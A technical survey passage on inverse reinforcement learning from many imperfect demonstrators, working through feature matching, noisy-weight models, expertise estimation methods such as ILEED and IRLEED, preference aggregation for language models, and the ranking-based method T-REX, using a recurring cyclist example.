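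In the cyclist example, the first feature counts road legs and the second counts final legs on the river path, with underlying weights of 8 and 10. The road has feature expectations (1, 0) and a return of 8, while the river has (0, 0.9) and a return of 9. Suppose each member of a large cycling club has her own weights, formed by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each underlying weight. About 77 per cent of the members prefer the river, and they take it every day.

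The uniform mixture picks one of the agents at random and follows her policy for a whole trajectory. Its feature expectations are the average of the agents' feature expectations, here about (0.23, 0.69), so it returns $8 \times 0.23 + 10 \times 0.69$, which is about 8.77 with unrounded values. A single cyclist who takes the river on a random 77 per cent of days has the same feature expectations and the same return. We can construct her policy from the observed trajectories without knowing anyone's weights. But her policy reproduces the club's mistakes, since taking the river every day would return 9.

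Noothigattu and colleagues name two algorithms that match features. The first is apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. It starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the reward weights under which the demonstrations most outperform every policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until no weights give the demonstrations a noticeable advantage. It outputs a random mixture of the collected policies.

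The second is the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. Its 2008 version handles random transitions only approximately, so Noothigattu and colleagues have to assume that the fit matches the features. The causal-entropy version doesn't need this assumption.

### How many agents are enough

Observed trajectories are finite in number and length, so their average features only approximate those of the mixture. Suppose every feature lies between −1 and 1 and $w^*$ has length at most 1. Suppose also that the learned policy's feature expectations are within $\varepsilon/3$ of the observed average. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the mixture's, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of agents $n$ and the length of each trajectory $L$ satisfy

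$$n \ge \frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad L \ge \log_{1/\gamma}\frac{3\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}.$$

The proof divides an allowed error of $\varepsilon$ equally among imperfect matching, randomness in the trajectories, and the rewards after step $L$.

Take three features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and a confidence of 95 per cent. The number of agents must be at least

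$$\frac{72 \times 3 \times \ln 40}{1^2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 79{,}680,$$

and each trajectory must have at least 38 steps. Returns in this problem can be as high as 17.3, so a tolerance of 1 is fairly loose. Halving it would require four times as many agents.

The bound is very conservative. In a simulated sailing problem with ten features and a discount factor of 0.95, it would require more than a million agents for a tolerance of 1. Noothigattu and colleagues used only 50 agents with 30 steps each, and apprenticeship learning achieved almost exactly the mixture's return.

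The guarantee holds for any set of individual weights. If half the agents wanted the opposite of what the other half wanted, feature matching would still reproduce the mixture's return, but the mixture would be worth little. The assumption that the agents are like-minded matters only for judging how good the mixture is.

### How far the mixture falls short

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $w^*$, and $\pi_i$ the policy of agent $i$. By her own weights, $\pi_i$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$, so $w_i \cdot \mu(\pi_i) \ge w_i \cdot \mu(\pi^*)$. Substituting $w_i = w^* + \eta_i$ and rearranging gives

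$$w^*\cdot\big[\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\pi_i)\big] \;\le\; \eta_i \cdot \big[\mu(\pi_i) - \mu(\pi^*)\big] \;\le\; \|\eta_i\|\,\frac{2\sqrt d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the return that agent $i$ loses, measured by the underlying weights. The last step holds because no discounted feature total can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. If each weight has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected length of the noise vector is at most $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the expected loss is at most $2d\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. With three features and a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is 0.6 for $\sigma = 0.01$ and 6 for $\sigma = 0.1$.

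More agents do not reduce this loss, because a larger group makes the same proportion of mistakes. The loss also does grow with $d$, as Noothigattu and colleagues show with an example. In a slightly adjusted version of it, an agent chooses once among actions with eleven features, of which only the first has any underlying value. One action has enough of that feature to be worth 0.275. The others offer every possible combination of the ten worthless features. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, an agent happens to like about half of the worthless features a little. One action combines exactly those features, and her small errors add up to make it worth about 0.4 to her on average. She therefore usually chooses an action with no underlying value.

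Ordinary problems may not contain such an action, but noise still worsens performance. In the sailing problem, where the underlying weights were between −1 and 1, the mixture returned 14.27 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 9.84 at $\sigma = 1$. By $\sigma = 10$, it did about as badly as choosing at random.

### The three-action example

Could a cleverer algorithm use the agents' data to find $\pi^*$ itself? Noothigattu and colleagues tried to prove that it could, and report their surprise at arriving at the opposite conclusion. Their argument uses a problem with one state and three actions, a, b and c. Leaving out a constant factor, the actions have the features

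$$a = (1,\,1), \qquad b = (2,\,-\delta), \qquad c = (-\delta,\,2),$$

where $\delta$ is now a positive number that we can choose. Let the underlying weights be (1, 1), so that action a pays 2 and the others pay $2 - \delta$.

An agent chooses a if both of her own weights are positive and neither is more than $1+\delta$ times the other. Otherwise she chooses b or c, which are equally common by symmetry. When $\delta$ is close to zero, almost nobody has weights balanced enough to choose a. As $\delta$ grows, the share choosing a rises smoothly until it includes everyone with two positive weights. At some $\delta$ in between, exactly a third of the agents choose each action. With Gaussian noise and a $\sigma$ of 1, this happens at a $\delta$ of about 0.9, when a is worth 2 and the others are each worth only 1.1.

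The next step adds two more features, which repeat the same numbers in a different order:

| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | −δ | 2 |
| b | 2 | −δ | 1 | 1 |
| c | −δ | 2 | 2 | −δ |

Action a is best under the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), and action b is best under (0, 0, 1, 1). The proof treats features with zero weight as irrelevant, so each case reduces to the two-feature example and produces a split of one third each. If that were right, we could not tell whether a or b was better even with unlimited data. According to the lemma, such a pair of weight vectors exists for every continuous noise distribution.

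But this step is a mistake. In the model, noise falls on all four weights. An agent whose underlying weight on feature 3 is zero still has a weight of her own on it, and this affects her choice. With $\sigma$ at 1 and $\delta$ at 0.9, the splits are in fact:

| Underlying weights | Choose a | Choose b | Choose c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 41% | 24% | 35% |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 24% | 41% | 35% |

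A researcher with enough data can easily tell these cases apart, and a different choice of features would not rescue the lemma for Gaussian noise. Take any two weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ with different best policies, and give the same noise $\eta$ to one agent of each type. Let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be the feature expectations of the policies they choose. Each agent prefers her own policy, so

$$(w_a+\eta)\cdot(\mu_a-\mu_b) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (w_b+\eta)\cdot(\mu_b-\mu_a)\ge 0.$$

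Adding these gives $(w_b - w_a)\cdot(\mu_b-\mu_a) \ge 0$. When the noise is close to zero, each agent follows the best policy for her underlying weights, and the inequality is strict. The two populations' feature expectations, averaged over the noise, must therefore differ, so the populations can't behave identically. The argument requires only that the noise has the same distribution in both populations and is sometimes close to zero.

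The one-third tie occurs if the noise affects only the weights that matter. In the first case, the agents would then disagree about features 1 and 2 and be exactly indifferent to the others. In the second, they would disagree only about features 3 and 4. A researcher who doesn't know which features people disagree about can't tell these two cases apart, however much data she has, so she has to assume something about the noise.

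### What the worst-case theorem establishes

Noothigattu and colleagues use the lemma to argue that no algorithm can outperform the uniform mixture in the worst case. They extend the example to six features and three weight vectors, each with a different best action and all supposedly producing the one-third split. Given this split, an algorithm must assign at least one action a probability of a third or less. If that action is the best one, the algorithm does no better than the mixture, which scores 1.4 out of a possible 2 here.

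This reasoning is valid if the tie is real. The theorem therefore holds when the researcher doesn't know which weights vary, but it fails for known Gaussian noise on every weight. Even where it holds, it concerns only the worst case, so the mixture may be easy to beat in a typical problem. Noothigattu and colleagues expect that the most popular action is very likely the best in randomly generated one-state problems.

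### Solving the one-state case

For a single state and Gaussian noise, they also give an algorithm that can recover the best action when it is unpopular. Let $\tilde Q_k$ be the share of agents who choose action $k$, and $Q(w)_k$ the share that the model predicts for underlying weights $w$. The algorithm minimises

$$-\sum_k \tilde Q_k \log Q(w)_k,$$

which is maximum likelihood under the noisy-utility model. The problem is convex, so that gradient descent can solve it, if for every action the differences between its features and those of the other actions are linearly independent. This requires at least $m-1$ features for $m$ actions.

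In the two-feature example with $\delta$ at 0.25, only about 13 per cent of agents choose a, and the rest divide equally between b and c, which suggests that the underlying weights are balanced. If both weights were zero, fewer than 4 per cent would choose a, so the weights must also be positive, and a is best. In simulations with 500 agents and a $\sigma$ of 1, choosing the most popular action failed whenever $\delta$ was clearly below 1. The algorithm was right every time except at the smallest values of $\delta$.

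A researcher who fitted Boltzmann choice to the same shares would badly misestimate the reward. Since a is the least popular action, the model must give it the lowest reward, with a weight of about −4.9 on each feature. The fitted policy still matches the feature expectations and earns the mixture's 1.78. But an agent that optimised the fitted reward would choose b or c and earn 1.75, while choosing a would earn it 2. The feature-matching guarantee covers only the policy that matches the features, and the inferred weights can have the wrong sign.

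Not knowing $\sigma$ is harmless here, because $\sigma$ trades off against the size of the weights, as beta does against the size of the reward. The shape of the noise distribution matters more. *A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model* (2023) credits Hotz and Miller (1993), among others, with showing how to recover average utilities from choice probabilities. Most methods of this kind assume that the researcher knows the noise distribution.

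In problems with many states, the best policy can still be identified if the noise is known, because the argument from average features also applies to sequences of actions. However, Noothigattu and colleagues knew of no existing method for computing this policy that would work directly in their general setting.

### Several intentions instead of one

An older line of research also assumes that each trajectory follows one fixed reward, but it doesn't assume that the rewards are similar. Babes-Vroman and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2011. It assumes that the unlabelled trajectories come from a few distinct intentions, each with its own reward function. The method uses the current rewards to estimate how likely each trajectory is to have come from each intention. It then refits each intention's reward to the trajectories, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

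The researcher has to choose the number of intentions in advance. Choi and Kim removed this requirement in 2012 with a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the data determine the number of groups. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had already developed a method that learns a separate reward for each trajectory but links the rewards through a shared prior. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives each cluster its own reward weights but applies the same constraints to all of them. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets intentions change in the middle of an episode, which no method that clusters whole trajectories allows.

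Clustering and the like-minded model call for different treatment of the same data. Suppose again that 13 per cent of people choose a and the rest split equally between b and c. They could be like-minded people with noisy weights, or they could form three groups, with the smallest valuing both features equally and each of the others valuing only one. One choice per person can't show which is true. If there are three groups, the people who value only feature 1 get a utility of 2 from action b and 1 from action a, so giving everyone action a would halve their utility. Several choices by each person, from varied sets of options, would show whether individual weights form tight groups or spread out around a centre. With those choices, a researcher could also estimate each person's deviation, as Beliaev and Pedarsani do.

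### Averaging people who disagree

Recent work on language models faces the same problem with simpler data, in which each person compares two answers. The usual procedure fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this does not in general recover the population's average utility. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the first answer by 1 unit of utility, and 30 per cent prefer the second by 10. The average person is 2.3 units better off with the second answer. But with Boltzmann choice at a beta of 1, about 51 per cent of comparisons favour the first, so the fitted reward does too. Making the minority's loss larger would hardly change the result, because they already choose the second answer almost every time.

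Aouad and colleagues avoid this error by assuming that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. The majority's choice between two options then shows which has the higher average utility. They look for a reward function whose rankings agree with as many comparisons as possible, ignoring the size of the differences. They tested this method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees, which is still large, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from 12 to 8 per cent.

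The Gaussian noise in the like-minded model is symmetric, so pairwise choices would help there too. In the example where only 13 per cent choose a from the full menu, 56 per cent would choose it over b, and the same proportion would choose it over c. Trajectories rarely provide such comparisons because a demonstrator usually has every option available. A researcher would need data from days when some routes were closed.

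Without symmetry, two populations can produce identical average win rates in every comparison but differ in total welfare (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). The survey also reports that when each person contributes one comparison, the best achievable welfare for some populations is at least roughly beta/2 times what any method obtains. The problem gets harder as people choose more reliably, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

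One way around this is to learn each person's weights before combining them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) questions each stakeholder separately, scales every weight vector to length 1 and averages them. Maximising the averaged reward then maximises average utility on that common scale. The choice of scaling matters because it gives a person with mild preferences as much influence as one with strong preferences. Another option is to use more than one reward. In simulated robot tasks, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) finds that grouping users with similar preferences gives higher welfare than pooling all their data, both on average and for the least satisfied 30 per cent.

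## Estimating how reliable each demonstrator is

People who want the same things can still differ in how reliably they pursue them. If we know who produced each trajectory, we can try to estimate each person's reliability along with the shared reward function. The estimate of the reward then gives more weight to reliable demonstrators, and nobody has to identify them in advance.

### Two cyclists with the same reward

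Suppose Ana and Ben both have the original rewards, so the river is worth 9 to each of them and the road 8. Over many mornings, Ana takes the river 95 per cent of the time and Ben 65 per cent. Under Boltzmann choice, the log odds of taking the better option equal beta times the gap in value:

$$\beta_{A}\,\Delta = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad \beta_{B}\,\Delta = \log\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62.$$

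If we assume that the gap $\Delta$ is the same for Ana and Ben, it cancels when we divide, so we can tell that Ana's beta is about 4.8 times Ben's without knowing the size of the gap.

If we pool Ana's and Ben's records, the river accounts for 80 per cent of the choices, and the log odds are 1.39. Pooling only changes the scale of the reward when there is one choice to explain, but with several choices it distorts the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Suppose they also choose between two routes home, where the gap is half as large. Ana then takes the better route 81 per cent of the time and Ben 58 per cent, which pools to 70 per cent and log odds of 0.82. From the pooled data, we would estimate that the second gap is 59 per cent as large as the first, when it is really 50 per cent.

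The second choice also lets us check the assumption that Ana and Ben share a reward. If they differ only in reliability, her log odds must be 4.8 times his on both choices. If Ben took the better route home 75 per cent of the time, his log odds would rise to 1.10 even though the gap halved. Carelessness can't explain that, so under Boltzmann choice he must value something differently from Ana.

A careless person's beta is hard to estimate because his log odds are close to zero. With 100 morning rides from each cyclist, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of their betas runs from roughly 2 to 10, and most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of Ben's beta.

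### Earlier work on expertise

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, studied the problem for one person at a time. They simulated people steering a robot across a grid with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid, and gave each person her own reward weights and level of randomness. They scored candidate pairs of reward weights and randomness level by how well each pair explained the trajectories, and fixed the overall size of the weights so that they could compare levels of randomness.

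Assuming the wrong weights made the estimates of expertise less accurate, and assuming the wrong expertise made the estimates of the weights less accurate. For the least expert people, 20 trajectories were too few to separate the two highest levels of randomness. Doubling the number of trajectories improved the joint estimate but did not help the method that assumed the wrong weights.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, turned to groups. Their method, ILEED, copies behaviour and doesn't infer a reward. It builds on a statistical tradition that goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the error rates of individual observers without knowing the right answers. When there is a finite set of actions, demonstrator $i$ follows a shared optimal policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise picks at random:

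$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal A|},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. This is the tremble model, with an expertise level that can vary from state to state. To compute it, ILEED learns a list of the skills that each state requires and a list of the skills that each demonstrator has, and compares the two.

If the optimal policy always takes the river, Ana's expertise is 0.90 and Ben's is 0.30. But the data fit equally well if the shared policy takes the river only 95 per cent of the time, which makes Ana's expertise 1 and Ben's one third. The ratio is 3 in both cases, so we can again recover only relative expertise from the data. The ratio depends on the error model, since Boltzmann choice gave 4.8 for the same rides.

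Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and prove that it disappears under certain conditions if we already know which skills each state requires. Roughly, the states must share skills, so that we can't lower everyone's expertise in one state without also changing it in others. The ambiguity is less likely to remain when there are more demonstrators.

In one grid task with moving obstacles, ILEED scored 0.91 out of about 1 when only one of ten simulated demonstrators was competent, while plain copying scored 0.18. ILEED also scored higher, 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten were equally competent, so its advantage in this task can't come entirely from telling good demonstrators from bad. On a robot task with human operators of mixed skill, ILEED averaged 66.4 per cent success over seven selections of the data, compared with 61.6 per cent for the strongest copying method. The two tied at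 78 per cent when they used all the data.

A test on chess endgames comes closest to checking the expertise estimates themselves against human skill. The researchers divided online players into five groups by rating but did not give the method the ratings. Estimated expertise rose with each group, from 0.921 for the weakest players to 0.933 for the strongest, although the estimates for the top two groups were almost identical.

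### Adding a deviation to each reward

ILEED treats every departure from the optimal policy as random, so it would misread a demonstrator who consistently pursues something slightly different. Beliaev and Pedarsani avoid this with the reward deviations that they fit alongside each beta. Their method, IRLEED, combines the persistent differences in taste of the like-minded model with Boltzmann step errors. Let $\theta$ be the shared reward weights. Demonstrator $i$ pursues $\theta + \epsilon_i$ and chooses according to

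$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the soft value. The researchers call the demonstrator accurate if $\epsilon_i$ is small and precise if $\beta_i$ is large. The log-likelihood adds up the log probabilities of all trajectories, each under its own demonstrator's policy:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\epsilon,\beta) = \sum_i \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal D_i} \log P(\tau \mid \theta, \epsilon_i, \beta_i).$$

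Here $\mathcal D_i$ is the set of trajectories from demonstrator $i$. To maximise the likelihood, we need to know how it changes with each parameter. Let $d_i$ be the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the totals that the model currently predicts for her. The parameters affect her behaviour only through the product $u_i = \beta_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$, and the derivative of her log-likelihood with respect to $u_i$ is $d_i$, as in ordinary maximum-entropy fitting. The chain rule then gives

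$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L = \sum_i \beta_i\,d_i, \qquad \nabla_{\epsilon_i}\mathcal L = \beta_i\,d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \beta_i} = (\theta+\epsilon_i)\cdot d_i.$$

The gradient for $\theta$ moves the shared reward towards features that the demonstrators collect more often than the model predicts, and it gives more weight to demonstrators with a high $\beta_i$. The gradient for $\epsilon_i$ makes the same correction for one demonstrator only. The gradient for $\beta_i$ compares the demonstrator's actual return with her predicted return, both measured under the reward she is thought to pursue. If she earns more than predicted, she must be more careful than her current $\beta_i$ implies, so it rises, and it falls if she earns less.

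The algorithm repeats two steps. It first solves the soft Bellman equations for each demonstrator's policy under the current parameters, and computes or simulates the feature totals that this policy would produce. It then moves all the parameters slightly along their gradients. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that likelihood methods, including those that estimate expertise, tend to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not it is optimal.

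### Why the shared reward is not unique

The gradient for $\theta$ is the sum of the gradients for the deviations. When the gradient for every deviation is zero, the gradient for $\theta$ is zero too, whatever value $\theta$ has. We can add any vector to $\theta$ and subtract it from every $\epsilon_i$ without changing any demonstrator's behaviour. Doubling a demonstrator's beta and halving her reward also leaves her behaviour unchanged.

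Each row of this table reproduces Ana's 95 per cent and Ben's 65 per cent:

| Explanation | Shared gap in favour of the river | Ana's deviation | Ben's deviation | Ana's beta | Ben's beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is less careful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.94 | 0.62 |
| Ben likes the river less | 1.78 | +1.16 | −1.16 | 1 | 1 |
| They share no preference | 0 | +2.94 | +0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| They share a preference for the road | −1 | +3.94 | +1.62 | 1 | 1 |

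More rides or more cyclists would not help, because each new cyclist brings a new deviation. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true $\theta$ maximises the likelihood, but they note that it is not the only maximiser. They also note that the likelihood allows the method to learn a shared reward of zero and a completely separate reward for each person. They offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than the ordinary method.

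The likelihood does not favour one explanation, so the result depends on the details of the algorithm. Suppose we first fit the shared gap to the pooled rides, with both betas at 1 and no deviations. The fitted gap is 1.39, and the model predicts 80 per cent for both cyclists. Ana is 15 points above the prediction and Ben is 15 points below, so their contributions to the gradient for $\theta$ cancel. A gradient step therefore raises Ana's beta and deviation and lowers both of Ben's.

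If the shared gap is held fixed and the deviations and betas follow their gradients in small steps, Ana's beta settles at 1.45 and Ben's at 0.68. The learning rates here are those from Beliaev and Pedarsani's first experiment, 0.1 for deviations and 0.05 for betas. The model fits perfectly and makes Ana 2.1 times as reliable as Ben. Equal learning rates would also give a perfect fit, but the ratio would be 2.8. Only a model with no deviations gives a ratio of 4.8.

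### What restores an answer

One remedy is to require the deviations to average zero. With both betas fixed at 1, this selects the second row of the table, because the shared reward must then be the average of the individual ones. A small penalty on the squared size of the deviations has the same effect when data are plentiful, since the average minimizes the total squared distance to the individual rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani add such a penalty in their larger experiments because they assume that each person's reward differs only slightly from the shared one.

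If the betas are free, a penalty on the deviations is not enough by itself, because doubling every beta while halving $\theta$ and every deviation leaves behaviour unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. This rescaling can be repeated without end unless we fix the length of $\theta$. With the length fixed, the penalised fit treats a difference in the direction of two people's weights as a difference in taste, and a difference in length as a difference in beta. Ana and Ben face one choice and both favour the river, so their weights differ only in length, and the fit returns the first row of the table. Someone who cares only mildly about everything will therefore appear careless, even if she chooses very carefully.

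All these remedies assume that errors in different people's rewards cancel out. Suppose every cyclist in town undervalues the river by 2 because of the same false belief about flooding. They all act as though the river were worth 7 and the road 8. The true deviations average −2, but the method forces its estimates to average zero, so the estimates show no deviations and a shared preference for the road. A penalty on deviations gives the same result, because treating a shared bias as part of the shared reward adds nothing to the penalty.

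Information from outside the trajectories can replace some of these assumptions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that collects a first set of demonstrations and then asks the person to give more while focusing on particular features. The researchers fit one reward to both sets but use different reliability values for each. In the second set, they give high reliability to the features the robot asked about and low reliability to the rest. They assume these values rather than estimate them, which is easier to defend when the request gives a reason to expect more care.

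### How IRLEED performed

The first experiment used a small grid world in which each square had its own reward weight. For each of 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators with 40 trajectories each, and repeated the test 100 times. The policy learned from IRLEED's shared reward earned 30.3 per cent more on average than the one learned by maximum-entropy fitting. The gain was largest when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, meaning they competently pursued the wrong reward. In one example, the demonstrators visited a corner too often, and maximum-entropy fitting gave that corner too much reward. IRLEED removed most of this error.

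The experiment's settings include no penalty on the deviations. The researchers let $\theta$ converge before updating the deviations and betas, and ran this cycle twice. This order of updates probably kept the shared reward close to the pooled estimate. They also drew the deviations independently, with an average of zero. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can remove individual errors, but it doesn't test errors that demonstrators share.

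The second experiment used two simulated control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with three demonstrators for each. The comparison method, inverse soft-Q learning, treats all the data as coming from one expert. These are the results for the spacecraft problem when the methods could learn only from recorded data. A score of 1 equals the best demonstrator's return.

| Demonstrators | ILEED | Inverse soft-Q learning | IRLEED |
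|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise and inaccurate | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Imprecise but accurate | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Precise but inaccurate | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Precise and accurate | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED helped most with the worst data and made almost no difference with clean data. Beating the best demonstrator is less impressive when all of them are poor. For example, the score of 1.34 in the first row corresponds to a return of about 229, less than the 277 earned by the best clean demonstrator. On the pole task, IRLEED and ILEED tied at 1.05 when the demonstrators were precise but inaccurate.

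The third experiment combined recordings of a trained program playing two Atari games with recordings of skilled people. Adding the human data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, while inverse soft-Q learning hardly improved. The people had played better than the program, but their recordings were harder to use because they came from screenshots with different colours and timing. A low beta or a large deviation here may therefore reflect how the game was recorded rather than a player's carelessness or different goals.

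The last experiment used a simulated hopping robot and data from one good, one mediocre and one very poor policy. IRLEED learned more from the mixture than inverse soft-Q learning did, but less than it learned from the good policy's data alone, so it didn't filter out the bad data completely.

Only the grid world experiment tests whether IRLEED finds the right reward. In the control and Atari experiments, IRLEED added each demonstrator's deviation to the action values instead of the reward, and the researchers measured only how well the learned policy performed. A good score in those experiments shows that the method separated more useful behaviour from less useful, but not that it correctly estimated the shared reward, the deviations and beta.

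### Mixtures of good and bad behaviour

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, measure reliability without a reward function. They assume that all demonstrators draw on the same two kinds of behaviour, one optimal and one suboptimal, and differ only in the proportions. If $p^*$ and $p^{\text{sub}}$ are the distributions of state–action pairs under the two behaviours, demonstrator $i$ produces

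$$p_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,p^*(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,p^{\text{sub}}(s,a),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is her expertise. Unlike ILEED, this model allows the bad behaviour to have a pattern, such as always turning the wrong way.

The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state–action pair. Suppose two demonstrators with expertise 0.9 and 0.1 supply equal amounts of data. The probability that the first demonstrator produced a given pair is 0.9 if the pair occurs only in optimal behaviour and 0.1 if it occurs only in suboptimal behaviour. If we know the expertise levels, we can therefore convert the classifier's predictions into the probability that each action was optimal. Since the levels are unknown, the method starts with random values, then repeatedly computes this probability for every pair and sets each demonstrator's expertise to the share of their pairs with a probability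 above one half.

Many different mixtures of optimal and suboptimal behaviour can usually produce the same data. Ana and Ben's rides fit a suboptimal behaviour that always takes the road, with expertise levels of 0.95 and 0.65. They also fit one that chooses by coin toss, with levels of 0.90 and 0.30. Pan and colleagues rule out the coin-toss behaviour by assuming that some actions occur only in optimal behaviour and others only in suboptimal behaviour. Ana's expertise is then about 1.5 times Ben's, compared with 3 times under the tremble model and 4.8 times under Boltzmann choice.

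Even with this assumption, the data don't show which behaviour is good. Levels of 0.05 and 0.35 fit the rides equally well if we call the road optimal. With zero deviations and a known reward, Boltzmann choice would avoid this problem by assuming that nobody has a negative beta. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to label a few state–action pairs and reverse all the scores if most of the labelled pairs are scored wrongly. They used five labels, but one worked about as well. Sometimes the estimated levels collapse to nearly the same value, and the method restarts with new random values.

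After this stage, a learner practises in the environment and receives more reward for actions that score as more likely to be optimal. The method keeps revising the scores as the learner improves. The researchers tested the method on four simulated robots with six demonstrators each. In one test the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the other from 0.05 to 0.15. The table compares the method's average return with those of the best competing method trained on the same data and a standard imitation method trained only on the optimal data.

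| Robot | Expertise | Best rival | Pan and colleagues | Optimal data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker | 0.1–0.9 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
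| Walker | 0.05–0.15 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

ILEED, one of the rival methods, scored 1,428 on the ant in the first test. These differences are large, but the researchers created the data by mixing state–action pairs from one good and one mediocre policy, exactly as their model assumes. Data built this way violate ILEED's assumption that errors are random. The researchers also set the fraction of data that their method treats as optimal to the true average. On the ant in the low-expertise test, where the true fraction was 0.1, a setting of 0.05 did almost as well, but 0.2 cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757. Someone with real data would have to guess this fraction, and a low guess would be safer.

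When expertise varied widely, the average error in the estimated levels was below 0.004. When all the demonstrators had low expertise, the method still ranked them correctly on average but overestimated every level. For the walker, it estimated true levels of 0.05 to 0.15 as 0.18 to 0.29. The classifier has few differences to learn from when the demonstrators are all similar.

Pan and colleagues aim to learn a good policy and say explicitly that they are not trying to recover the reward. Their scores measure how strongly an action distinguishes good behaviour from bad. An action that is equally common in both gets the same middling score whether it is essential or pointless, so the scores do not show how much anyone values it.

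## Using rankings or quality bounds in place of an error model

Ana and Ben's rides fitted several incompatible estimates of their reliability, and more rides would not have shown which estimate was right. But someone may know something that can't be learned from the rides, such as which of two rides was better, or how much reward a given cyclist could be losing at most. A researcher can then use that knowledge to infer the reward without describing how the mistakes arise.

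### Successes and failures

The crudest ranking has two grades. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes two early methods that used it. Grollman and Billard (2011) learned from people who tried a task and always failed, but someone had to sort the failures by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) adapted maximum-entropy fitting so that the policy matches the average features of the successful demonstrations and not those of the failed ones. Their method requires a label for every demonstration and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

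### T-REX

Brown and colleagues' own method, T-REX, takes trajectories ranked from worst to best. A neural network $r_\theta$ assigns a reward to each state, and the return of a trajectory is the sum $R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s\in\tau} r_\theta(s)$. The method turns the returns of two trajectories into the probability that the second is better:

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

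It then chooses the network's parameters to minimise the pairwise ranking loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i),$$

which adds up over all pairs in which the ranking places $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high return under the fitted reward.

The first formula is Boltzmann choice between two trajectories, with beta set to 1. T-REX therefore still contains an error model, but it describes the judge who ranks the trajectories, not the demonstrators. The fitted reward no longer depends on how often the demonstrators did something. When we pooled three cyclists' rides, the one who wrongly feared a flood shifted the fitted reward towards the road. If a judge ranks every river ride above every road ride, T-REX assigns the river a higher reward, however few river rides there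 are.

A perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order, just as a perfect demonstrator does. With such a judge, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two returns grows, so the size of the fitted gap depends on when training stops. If only 73 per cent of judges prefer the river ride, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.

T-REX compares short pieces of trajectories to get more training examples from a small ranking. Each piece takes its label from the trajectory it came from, which makes some labels wrong, since a bad trajectory can contain a good stretch.

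### How T-REX performed

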